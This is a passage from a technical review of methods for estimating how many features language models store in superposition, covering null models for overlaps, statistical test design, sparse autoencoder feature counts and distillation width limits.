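R equals 1 when all the leverage scores are equal and grows as they become uneven. For example, if half the features have 1.5 times the average leverage and the other half have 0.5 times, R is about 1.34 at 65 features per dimension.

The paper applies this measure to 40 published matrices with widths from 576 to 4,096. Twenty-four hold the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders, and 16 are weight matrices from a model that mixes attention with convolutions. Seven random matrices of matching shapes, used as controls, had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 trained matrices had higher ratios than their controls, ranging from 1.0055 to 1.2018.

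Learned directions were therefore slightly worse than random ones by this standard. This isn't necessarily a defect, since the toy networks of Guo, Liu and Gore also gave frequent features more leverage than rare ones, and doing so lowered their loss. Some of the gap may also come from dictionary entries that never become active. These entries still count as directions and change the leverage of the others, and removing them would require activation data that the paper did not use.

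Uneven leverage could also be a by-product of fitting autoencoders. The paper tests this with two sets of published autoencoders trained with the same recipe on the same text, one on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and the other on a copy with random weights. The ratios were only 1.0038 to 1.0065 for the random-weight copy, and they were higher for the trained model in all ten layers. So the excess seems to come mostly from what the model learned. However, all ten comparisons involve a single pair of models, and even the untrained copy had ratios slightly above those of purely random matrices.

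The paper also trained 400 small networks, most with two features per dimension. For each network, it calculated how many features can be active before some feature becomes unreadable, meaning that no linear rule with a threshold can tell on every possible input whether that feature is present. At 200 dimensions and 400 features, networks trained to minimize the fourth power of their errors had a ratio of 1.0002, against 1.0049 for random directions. These ratios, which reflect averages, differ by less than half a percent, but the limit was eight active features for the trained networks and six for the random directions.

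Training with squared error instead gave ratios of about 19 to 32, and some features became unreadable as soon as two were active. A ratio far above the minimum can therefore reveal a badly arranged network, though a ratio near the minimum isn't enough to tell that a network was trained.

The advantage of training over chance shrank in relative terms as the networks grew. The worst feature's limit, measured on a continuous scale, was 1.42 times the random value at 50 dimensions and 1.18 times at 400. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, and the wider ones may have needed more. Four widths are too few to extrapolate to a language model, but they give no reason to expect a large advantage there.

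### The largest overlap

Training could reduce the largest overlap far below its chance level, but not the average overlap. A classical construction from coding theory places 525,312 directions in 1,024 dimensions with no overlap above 1/32, or about 0.031. The same number of random directions would have a largest overlap of about 0.21.

If 50,257 directions are chosen at random in 768 dimensions, the cosine between any two of them follows roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.036. A cosine of 0.15 is more than four standard deviations from zero, which would be remarkable for a single pair chosen in advance, but many of the 1.26 billion pairs will reach it by chance.

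| Cosine above this size, either sign | Standard deviations from zero | Expected number of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.8 | 7 million |
| 0.15 | 4.2 | 37,000 |
| 0.20 | 5.5 | 28 |
| 0.22 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 6.9 | 0.0025 |

The largest overlap should therefore be around 0.22. In nine out of ten random matrices, it would fall between about 0.213 and 0.235.

Testing every pair raises the problem of multiple comparisons. With a 5 percent significance level for each pair, about 63 million pairs would count as significant in a matrix with no structure. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of pairs, which raises the cut-off to a cosine of about 0.235. That makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also misses any real relation with a smaller cosine. A less strict approach compares the number of pairs above a cut-off with the number expected by chance.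 If a trained matrix had 370,000 pairs with a cosine above 0.15, roughly one in ten would be there by chance, although we could not tell which ones.

The 1.26 billion cosines all come from the same 50,257 directions, so they aren't all independent. For random directions, the overlap of A with B is independent of the overlap of A with C, but if A is close to both B and C, then B and C must be fairly close to each other. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) notes that the usual methods for extreme values fail because of this dependence. It instead uses the Chen–Stein method, which shows that the number of very rare events approximately follows a Poisson distribution even when the events depend weakly on one another. The chance of finding no pair above a high cut-off is then about e⁻ˣ, where x is the expected number of such pairs.

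For a dimension m that grows in proportion to log n, the paper also gives a limit for the largest overlap. It amounts to

√(1 − exp(−4·log n / m))

For GPT-2, the limit formula gives 0.234, slightly above the direct estimate of 0.22, because it leaves out corrections that still matter at this size.

In trained matrices, dependence between pairs is a more serious problem. Suppose 100 tokens almost never occurred in the training text and their rows ended up pointing in nearly the same direction. All 4,950 pairs of these tokens would have cosines near 1, for the same reason. A test that treated the pairs as independent findings would greatly overstate the evidence.

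The choice of null model matters even more. GPT-2's average cosine of 0.27 is above 0.22, the largest overlap that chance would produce among all its pairs. Most pairs of tokens in the raw matrix would therefore look unusually similar when compared with random directions centred on zero, mainly because of the shared vector. Even after removing it, related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" would push the largest overlap well above 0.22, so a large maximum is weak evidence about packing. If the largest overlap between unrelated tokens were well below 0.22, that would be good evidence that training had spread them apart.

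Large negative overlaps would also be informative, because random directions at GPT-2's size rarely have a cosine below about −0.22. Small toy networks often store two features in opposite directions, which gives a cosine of −1, but Luisto found no cosines near −1 in any of the models. This does not quite rule out opposite pairs, since adding GPT-2's shared vector to two opposite directions would raise their cosine to about −0.46.

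### Width and the closest neighbour

The largest overlap in a set describes only one pair. To measure how crowded a typical feature is, we can find each direction's largest overlap with any other direction and average the results. For random directions, this average is easy to calculate even for sets too large to generate.

| Random directions | Dimensions | Average overlap with closest neighbour |
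|---|---|---|
| 50,257 | 768 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 768 | 0.16 |
| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 0.08 |

For concepts with random directions, the overlap between a concept and its closest neighbour is roughly √(2·log n / m), where n is the number of concepts and m is the number of dimensions. Going from 100,000 concepts in 768 dimensions to 10 trillion in 8,192 multiplies log n by only 2.6 but m by 10.7, so closest neighbours interfere about half as much.

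Adding random directions to a wide layer therefore increases pairwise overlap only slightly. But this doesn't show that a real layer could use 10 trillion features, because the calculation doesn't include how many are active at once or whether training would store them.

The calculation shows that small overlaps are poor evidence that a layer stores few features. Someone who sampled directions from a wide model might find that the closest neighbours overlapped by about 0.08, but ten trillion random directions would give the same result.

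### Counting filled cells

Another approach is to divide the space into cells and count how many contain at least one feature. For example, a cell can hold all the features whose directions have their largest coordinate, in absolute value, on the same axis and with the same sign. A layer with m dimensions then has 2m cells. If features are spaced apart, they should leave fewer cells empty than random directions would.

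This is the classical occupancy problem, usually described as throwing balls into boxes at random. Random directions are equally likely to fall in each cell, so any one of them misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/(2m). The expected number of empty cells after n directions is therefore

2m × (1 − 1/(2m))ⁿ

For 20 random features in five dimensions, the expected number of empty cells is 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2 out of ten. Random directions fill all ten cells about 21 percent of the time, so a trained toy network with no empty cells would be only weak evidence that training spread the features out. Finding exactly two features in every cell would be stronger evidence, since random directions produce that only about once in 42,000 attempts.

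At GPT-2's size, there are 1,536 cells and about 33 tokens per cell. If the token directions were random, the expected number of empty cells would be about 10⁻¹¹, so every cell would almost certainly be filled. Filling them all takes an average of about 12,200 random directions, and GPT-2 has about four times as many tokens. This average comes from the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set. Because the null model is almost certain to fill every cell, finding all the cells filled isn't evidence of learned spacing.

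Counting tokens per cell would avoid this saturation. By chance, the emptiest cell would hold about 16 tokens and the fullest about 53, and a trained matrix might have a narrower or wider range. But cells become less informative as the width grows. A random direction is typically about 42 degrees from its nearest axis in five dimensions, but about 83 degrees in 768 dimensions, which is almost perpendicular. At that width, two tokens in the same cell have little more in common than two tokens in different cells.

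The cells also depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the whole matrix moves tokens between cells but leaves every overlap unchanged. A shared vector with a few large coordinates could put most tokens in the same few cells and leave many others empty, even if the tokens were easy to tell apart.

No published study appears to have used an "occupancy test" of this kind to count the features stored in a production language model. The closest use of the name is in *ATLAS* (2026), which measures how similarly two sets of activations fill the same region of a model's activation space. One set comes from runs with an informative "constitution", a text of guiding principles, and the other from a random control.

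*ATLAS* sets maximums of 0.55 and 0.65 for two normalized distances between the sets. In the region where the sets were most alike, the first distance was 1.02 to 1.07, which failed, and the second was 0.23 to 0.24, which passed. In a broader region, both failed. The test has a control and fixed thresholds, but it compares distributions of activations and does not measure how many features the model stores or could store.

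### Designing a test that can fail

Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether a statistical test could detect superposition. Existing methods are enough to design a test for the narrower question of whether training has packed a known set of directions better than chance would.

The choice of control decides what the test can show. Each of the following keeps some properties of the trained matrix and removes others.

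| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Number of tokens and width | All other structure |
| Random rows with the same mean and covariances | The shared vector and any uneven use of dimensions | Relations between particular tokens |
| Each column shuffled among tokens | The values in each coordinate | Links between coordinates and between tokens |
| Untrained weights | Architecture and starting values | Everything learned |

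The second control matters because features may occupy only part of a layer's space. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) measured 4,516 directions for intersections on a map in a layer with 1,600 dimensions. The average absolute cosine between them was 0.073, compared with 0.020 for random directions in the same space. But 244 dimensions captured 90 percent of the variance among them, and random directions spread evenly over 244 dimensions would average about 0.051. Much of the difference therefore comes from the features occupying a small subspace rather than from how they are arranged within it.

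A comparison within the trained set can then test for a particular arrangement. Among intersections that allow the same moves, *World Modeling in Transformers* found an average cosine of 0.290 for the closest fifth of pairs on the map and 0.213 for the farthest fifth. Both groups are in the same subspace, so its size doesn't explain the difference. This is good evidence of learned organization, although here it makes neighbouring features overlap more rather than keeping them apart.

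Shuffling the entries within each column keeps the average row, and therefore the vector that the rows share. But the result depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the matrix first would give a different control. Random rows with the same covariance as the real rows avoid this problem.

A control with untrained weights matters most when testing activations, because a network's architecture and input can create structure before any learning. Shi and colleagues describe a study of chess-playing models in which probes on a network with random weights scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights. Castling rights are related to the move number and the form of the game record, so the probes could score well even though the network had not learned chess. For an embedding matrix, the untrained control is usually just another set of random directions.

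*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of superposition can mistake a neuron's response to one word with several senses for a response to unrelated features. As a baseline, it calculated this effect from the raw token embeddings. In every left-to-right language model tested, the effect was already larger than the baseline in the first layer's neurons. A test on activations should therefore separate comparisons between senses of the same word from comparisons between different words.

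The average squared overlap is a poor statistic for testing whether training keeps unrelated tokens apart, because the control with matched covariances reproduces it almost automatically. One alternative is to remove the average row, select pairs of unrelated tokens without looking at the matrix, and count how many have a cosine above 0.15. If training keeps unrelated tokens apart, there should be fewer such pairs than in the control. For a full set of random directions at GPT-2's size, the expected count is about 37,000 with a standard deviation of about 190, so random variation within a matrix would not hide a 10 percent shortfall.

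Planted features can show whether the test works before anyone uses it on a language model. The experimenter generates a matrix with a known arrangement, adds realistic complications such as a shared vector, and checks how often the test detects the arrangement. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* did something similar, checking its measures on artificial data with known sparsity and on other distributions before applying them to language models. Planted features also show what a test will miss. If an otherwise random GPT-2-sized matrix contains one planted pair with a cosine of 0.20, a test based on the largest overlap will not find it, because about 28 random pairs overlap at least as much.

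Candidate features that come from activations need their own controls. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* proposes a test that disturbs a model's activations along candidate feature directions and measures whether the model responds differently to those directions than to mixtures of them. The controls include random directions, random differences and principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance. The paper also reproduces the effect in a toy model with known features. These controls make it harder to mistake a general response to any disturbance for evidence of particular features.

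Researchers should fix the statistic, the cut-off and the direction of the predicted effect before measuring the trained models. Moving the cut-off can change a result completely, as happens with Guha's capacity estimates when it moves by one standard deviation. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* recorded a prediction of 10.79 for the worst feature's limit before its widest networks were trained, and the measured value was 10.51. An earlier version of the paper reported that one comparison changed sign with width, but this resulted from a mistake in selecting a threshold, and the claim was withdrawn.

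The last decision is what to count as one observation. For a claim about language models in general, each model counts as one observation, because token pairs from one matrix share a training run and a vocabulary. More pairs make the measurement of that matrix more precise, but they can't show that another model would give the same result. The ten layers in the SmolLM2 comparison also count as one observation for this purpose.

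*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) classified 1,330 combinations of concept, layer and setting as causally active or inactive. It resampled the 122 underlying concepts, keeping all the results for each concept together, and got a 95 percent interval of 37 to 47 percent for the active share. Treating the 1,330 results as independent would give an interval of about 39 to 45 percent, roughly half as wide. Resampling whole models would probably give a wider interval than resampling concepts, since the concepts came from only six pairs of model and task.

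A power calculation then gives the number of models needed. Let Δ be the smallest difference between trained and control matrices that would matter, and let s be the standard deviation of that difference across models. For an 80 percent chance of detecting Δ at the 5 percent significance level, the approximate number of models is

7.85 × (s/Δ)²

If Δ equals s, the formula gives eight models, or about ten after allowing for s being an estimate. If Δ is half of s, the test needs about 34. A sign test can work with fewer when every model gives the same result. Six models would all agree by chance about 3 percent of the time, and five would about 6 percent of the time.

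These numbers apply only if the models are independent, and models of different sizes from the same family are not. The Pythia models, for example, share their training data and tokenizer. Testing ten sizes of one family shows how the result changes with size, but provides much less evidence about whether it would hold for a model that another company trained on different text.

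## Counting features with sparse autoencoders

In tests on vocabulary matrices, researchers start with a list of known length and check whether its members behave like features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, from a model's activations, and researchers then try to match these directions to features. If each dictionary entry corresponds to one feature, the number of entries in use estimates n, the number of stored features, and the average number of entries active on one token estimates k, the number of features active at once.

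### The settings behind the counts

The experimenter chooses the number of dictionary entries, which caps the count of stored features, and also controls how many entries are active. In one common version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where h is the activation vector, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and fᵢ is the value of entry i, which is never negative. Each entry's direction has length 1. The constant λ sets the penalty for activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer entries active. Other versions fix the number outright, either on every token (TopK) or only on average across a batch of tokens (BatchTopK).

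In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with the number of active entries per token set to 80, 115, 160, 225 or 320. If we read these settings as measurements of k, we would get five different values for the same layer. The differences matter because the width a layer needs depends far more on k than on n.

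GPT-2 can represent only about 30 to 100 features at a time, according to a passing remark in an online post about how language models memorize facts. The post says SAEs suggest this range but gives no measurement, so the range may reflect the settings researchers usually choose for SAEs more than it reflects GPT-2.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released in March 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the dictionary sizes and the share of entries that never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column is calculated from those figures.

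| Dictionary entries | Unused | In use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 entries were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest and about 11 times as many in use. The number in use was still rising at the largest size, so 11.7 million is not an estimate of where it would stop. The unused entries may be due to the training method rather than a lack of features left to find, since the researchers expected better training methods to reduce their number.

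The best dictionary size for the same model also grew with the computing budget, roughly as a power law. For each budget, the researchers looked for the combination of dictionary size and training time with the lowest loss.

Many of the entries are easy to interpret. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is good evidence that the dictionary contains real features, but the researchers describe their set as incomplete. They also did not disclose the model's size, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the number of features per dimension.

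### Effective features

A simple count gives an entry that was active once the same weight as one that is active all the time. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that depends on how much each entry is used. They run an SAE on a sample of inputs, add up the values of each entry, and divide by the total for all entries. This gives entry i a share pᵢ of the activity. The number of effective features is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares:

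F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If ten entries have equal shares, F is 10. If one entry has half the activity and the other nine divide the rest equally, F is 6. The ratio of F to the layer's width (F/N in the paper, F/m here) is the number of effective features per dimension. Bereska and colleagues treat a ratio above 1 as superposition.

They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This interpretation is too strong, because the ten features in the second example still need ten dimensions to have perpendicular directions. F also does not depend on which entries are active together. It is the same for ten entries that are always active and ten that are active one at a time, so it contains no information about k.

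To check the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, with features ranging from almost always active to almost always absent. They then trained SAEs with 40 entries on the networks' activations. The resulting values of F/m correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. This is good evidence that the measure can rank networks by their amount of superposition, but weaker evidence that the counts themselves are accurate, since doubling every count would not change the correlation.

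A second check varied the dictionary size. The networks had 64 neurons and learned three tasks, each of which was to tell whether the sum of four bits is odd or even. With a weak sparsity penalty, F kept growing as the dictionary grew. With a moderate penalty, F levelled off, and with a very strong one, the SAE suppressed real features.

Bereska and colleagues then applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a language model with 512 dimensions per layer, using published SAEs with 32,768 entries each. The count was highest in an early feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The paper's text gives F as 5,600 for this block, or 11 per dimension, with about 21,000 entries active, but the caption of the accompanying plot gives 10,000, or about 20 per dimension.

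Either value would imply superposition if the SAE's entries were the model's features. But F can be far below the number of stored features when some are much more active than others. If each of a million features had activity inversely proportional to its rank, F would be about 11,000. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks measured with the same SAE settings and do not treat it as a literal count. Researchers have also used SAE counts to predict how wide a student model must be, which tests whether such counts have practical meaning.

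### Splitting, absorption and mixing

The entries that minimize an SAE's loss need not be the model's own features. Suppose a layer has 200 dimensions, one for each of 100 colours and 100 objects. Every input contains one colour and one object, each at strength 1. An SAE with one entry per feature can reconstruct every input perfectly with two active entries and a sparsity penalty of 2λ.

An SAE with 10,000 entries could instead have one entry for each combination, such as "red car". That entry's direction is halfway between red and car, and a value of √2 reconstructs the input perfectly. The penalty falls to about 1.41λ, so the loss is lower with 10,000 entries than with 200. The SAE would then have 50 entries per dimension, even though the layer has no superposition.

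This is an extreme case of feature splitting, in which one feature of the model is spread over several dictionary entries. A count that levels off doesn't rule out splitting, because the count in this example would also level off, but at 10,000, when there were no more combinations to find. Bereska and colleagues suggest that it might help to compare dictionaries of different sizes and count entries separately only if they activate independently.

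Absorption occurs when one feature implies another. Every golden retriever is a dog, so an input about a golden retriever contains both features. An SAE with separate entries for "dog" and "golden retriever" is penalized for activating both. It can reduce the penalty by adding the dog direction to the retriever entry and leaving the dog entry inactive for retrievers. The dictionary still has two entries, but only one is active where the model has two active features. The estimate of k is then too low, and the entry labeled "dog" doesn't activate for golden retrievers.

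When a dictionary is too small, training can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing several related features in one entry, which researchers call hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, argue that SAEs for language models always have fewer entries than the model has features, so hedging would be common. Hedging makes the count of stored features too low, but splitting makes it too high, and both can occur in the same dictionary. We therefore can't tell from a dictionary's size alone whether the count is too high or too low.

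### Different dictionaries for the same model

SAEs start training from random weights, and the random seed can affect which entries they learn. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's study *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Bereska and colleagues warn that training an SAE from a new initialization may change the feature count for the same network.

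If each dictionary were a random sample from one fixed list of features, the overlap between two dictionaries could be used to estimate the length of the list. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population the same way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If two SAEs with 10,000 entries each had 3,000 entries in common, the estimate would be 10,000 × 10,000 / 3,000, or about 33,000 features.

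But SAEs find frequent features more easily, so two dictionaries share more entries than two random samples would, which makes the estimate too low. Many of the unmatched entries could also be different ways of splitting or mixing the same features, which would make the estimate too high. A mismatch between seeds shows that at least one dictionary is incomplete or wrong, but not how many features the model has.

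### The unexplained remainder

The variance that an SAE fails to explain could contain a huge number of features or none. At the limits reported for Claude 3 Sonnet, 300 active entries explain 65 percent of the variance. If features are independent, equally strong and nearly perpendicular, the other 35 percent corresponds to about 160 more active features per token.

The number of stored features behind those 160 depends on how rare the features are. The same remainder could come from 1.6 million features that each occur once in 10,000 tokens, or from 160 million that each occur once in a million tokens.

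The unexplained variance could also come from errors in the features the SAE already has. The sparsity penalty tends to make their values too small. For a single active entry, the value that minimizes the loss is λ/2 below the true one, so even a dictionary with every correct direction leaves some variance unexplained. Structure that isn't a sum of a few directions would also add to the remainder.

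### Circles and other curves

Some of a model's variables don't correspond to single directions. Suppose a layer represents the time of day as a point on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Three dictionary entries placed 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. If only one entry can be active at a time, the reconstruction improves as more entries are placed around the circle.

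| Entries around the circle | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 12 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.03% |

Adding another entry always brings a small gain, so the number an SAE uses depends on how much room its dictionary has, even though the model's variable stays the same. Surfaces with more dimensions need far more entries for the same accuracy, and a few of them could take up much of a dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left curved features out of their benchmark and note that evaluating SAEs on them is hard.

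### Features too rare to appear

Counting a model's features also requires estimating how many haven't been observed, because a sample of text can miss rare ones. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million, the size used to identify unused entries in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and the dictionary size needed to include it. This suggests that larger dictionaries include rarer features, as well as splitting common ones.

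Ecologists have statistical methods for this problem. The Chao estimator, for example, gives a²/(2b) as an estimated minimum for the number of unseen species, where a is the number of species seen exactly once and b is the number seen exactly twice. If 2,000 species appeared once and 1,000 appeared twice, at least 2,000 more probably remain unseen.

The same calculation on an SAE could estimate how many of its unused entries would become active in a larger sample. It couldn't estimate how many features have no entry, because those are never observed. F avoids part of the problem by giving rare entries little weight. In Pythia-70M it stabilized after about 20,000 text samples, but a stable F doesn't mean most features have appeared.

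### Random directions as a control

SAE counts need a null model, as the overlaps between token vectors did. Korznikov and colleagues built several null models by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest. In their main experiments, they used dictionaries of 73,728 entries on a layer of Gemma-2-2B with 2,304 dimensions.

With a "frozen decoder", the entries keep their random directions, and training adjusts only how the SAE selects among them. With a "frozen encoder", the weights that determine when each entry is active stay random, but training can change each entry's threshold and direction. With a "soft-frozen decoder", the directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

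The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active entries. "Probing" is the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as the language of a text, from the single most relevant entry. "Editing" measures whether changing some entries can alter one attribute of a thing, such as the country Paris is in, without altering its other attributes. The frozen decoder in the table uses random directions with the same covariance as real activations.

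| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The entries of the soft-frozen SAE were also nearly as easy to interpret as those of the fully trained SAE. A language model wrote a description of each entry and then used it to predict where the entry would be active. Its accuracy was 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

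About 0.1 percent of dictionary entries were unused in fully trained SAEs, compared with 0.5 percent in SAEs whose decoders were frozen at random directions. That leaves about 73,650 entries in use with learned directions and 73,360 with random ones. The number of entries active per token was the same in both because the experimenters set it. So neither the number of entries in use nor the number active per token can distinguish a learned dictionary from a random one.

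The case against the other measures is less clear. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines on variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20, although Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match them. The best-scoring baselines also differ between measures.

The soft-frozen decoder isn't very close to random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting direction. Between random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 would be about 29 standard deviations from zero. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that soft-frozen directions have almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but the directions could still learn a lot without reaching it. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control for learned directions, and it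 did much worse on variance and editing.

Several SAE entries may represent a concept together, in which case testing them one at a time is unfair to SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing test with five entries and found that the best baseline scored only 3 to 8 percent lower than the fully trained SAE. If entries do represent concepts together, counting them would not give the number of features.

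Another defence is that SAEs are useful. Shi and colleagues conclude that SAEs and other methods of recovering features support detection and intervention in particular settings, despite their known failures. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. An entry can be useful for finding or changing a concept even if the dictionary as a whole is a poor list of the model's features.

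### Counting when the answer is known

Researchers can use artificial data to compare an SAE's dictionary with the true list of features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features with random directions. On average, 20 features were active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries to match.

When all 3,200 features were equally frequent, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only three features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its dictionary entries. If all the entries were in use, counting them would give the correct number of stored features even though the SAE had found almost none of them. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost no features, but a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent.

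When features occurred with unequal frequencies, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the fully trained version.

These artificial layers are very crowded. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the rule for sparse optimization, k·log(n/k) with the constant set to 1, gives a width of about 101, and the layer has 100 dimensions. Crowding makes the test unusually hard, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the TopK SAE succeeded on equally frequent features in the same space.

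*SynthSAEBench* is larger and less crowded. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active at once on average. Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. Some features also tend to occur together, and feature frequencies follow a power law.

The benchmark's recommended SAEs have 4,096 entries, to imitate SAEs that have fewer entries than the language model has features. They can therefore count at most a quarter of the benchmark's 16,384 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a "perfect oracle" as one of its controls, with the true directions and exact values of the 4,096 most frequent features. The oracle gets perfect scores for those features, but it omits the other 12,288.

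Trained SAEs are imperfect detectors even of the features they can represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested each entry as a detector for the feature it matched best, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the entry's detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it finds. The best type of SAE averaged about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract.

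An SAE that reconstructs activations better doesn't necessarily detect features better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose entries one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. With fewer dimensions, and therefore more interference, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. Bal's replication of the toy experiments also found that an SAE could reconstruct activations more accurately while recovering fewer features.

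Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that current SAEs fail even when every feature is a direction, so more complicated geometry can't be the only reason they fail on real models. Their benchmark is much easier than language in one respect, because even its rarest features, with a base frequency of one in 2,000 samples, would appear about 100,000 times in a training run of 200 million samples. The benchmark therefore can't show how many features an SAE would miss because of their rarity.

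### Interference in a model's weights

Overlap between features should also affect the connections between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) look for this effect in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Suppose one set of features influences another through a layer of m dimensions. Multiplying out the model's weights gives a table of effective weights, one for every pair of features. This table has rank at most m, so if the ideal table has a higher rank, some of the effective weights must be wrong. Olah and colleagues call these errors interference weights.

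One experiment used pairs of toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each network trained from a different random seed. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A graph comparing the two networks therefore showed a cluster of matching useful weights and a separate cloud of interference weights.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, produced similar graphs from a one-layer language model. It used an SAE to find features and calculated how much each one raises or lowers every token's score. A feature for Hebrew text, for example, had large weights for some tokens and many small weights around zero. Comparing features from two separately trained models also gave a pattern like the one in the toy networks.

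This suggests that features overlap in a trained transformer, but the evidence rests on a resemblance between graphs. Small weights that differ between models could also be left over from random initialization. The toy networks resembled the language model most closely when Olah and colleagues stopped training them early, which makes this explanation harder to dismiss. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

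A more direct test would remove one effective weight at a time and measure the change in the model's loss. Removing an interference weight should leave the loss unchanged or reduce it. In the toy networks, some large weights were interference and some small ones were useful, so size alone does not reliably distinguish them. Olah and colleagues think the test is feasible for a small number of weights in a real model, but not for all. A dictionary with 34 million entries has about 10¹⁵ pairs, and they worry that a full account of a large model will eventually need billions of features.

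## Experiments that load or narrow a real model

Researchers can also test capacity by giving a model less room, or making it hold more, and seeing where its performance breaks down. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, trained narrow copies of a language model and compared their losses with a predicted minimum width. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, left the model unchanged and packed as much text as they could into a single input vector.

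### A minimum width for a smaller copy

In knowledge distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Small students often stop improving at a loss well above zero, called a loss floor. Sarkar and Deka propose that this happens because the student's layers are too narrow to store all the teacher's features.

Their capacity formula assumes that every feature is active with the same probability p. A layer of m dimensions can then hold at most m·g features, where

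g = 1/(p·ln(1/p))

A student therefore needs a width of n/g to store n features. Since k averages pn, this minimum width is

n/g = k·ln(n/k)

Sarkar and Deka use this expression as an exact limit. The width for sparse optimization and the critical width in *Emergent phases of superposition* have the same form, but they are growth rates for sparse features. The expression can't be exact for common features, because their paper gives g as 1 when every feature is always active, but ln(1/p) is then zero, which makes g infinite.

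In theory, a student below the minimum width keeps the m·g most important features and drops the rest. Its predicted loss is the sum of the dropped features' importances, each weighted by that feature's mean squared activation. This prediction relies on the assumptions that students store features in order of importance and that hidden-layer width is the main bottleneck.

Sarkar and Deka first tried the formula on Elhage and colleagues' toy network, with 10 to 40 features and up to ten dimensions. Predicted and actual losses correlated at 0.93. The reported agreement was best when each feature was active on one input in a hundred, but the formula is wrong even then. It allows 21.7 features per dimension, so it predicts that one dimension can hold 20 features, but a one-dimensional layer of this kind can separate at most two, one on each side of zero. The agreement may be good only because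 every loss is small when features are that rare.

### Predicted and observed losses

The teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. Sarkar and Deka trained SAEs with 32,768 entries on three of its layers, using 300 million tokens. They counted an entry as a feature if it was active on more than one token in 100,000, and measured each feature's importance by its mean squared value.

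| Layer | Features (n) | Active per token (k) | Predicted minimum width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31,006 | 234.9 | 1,147 |
| 12 | 28,665 | 218.3 | 1,065 |
| 16 | 29,169 | 249.0 | 1,186 |

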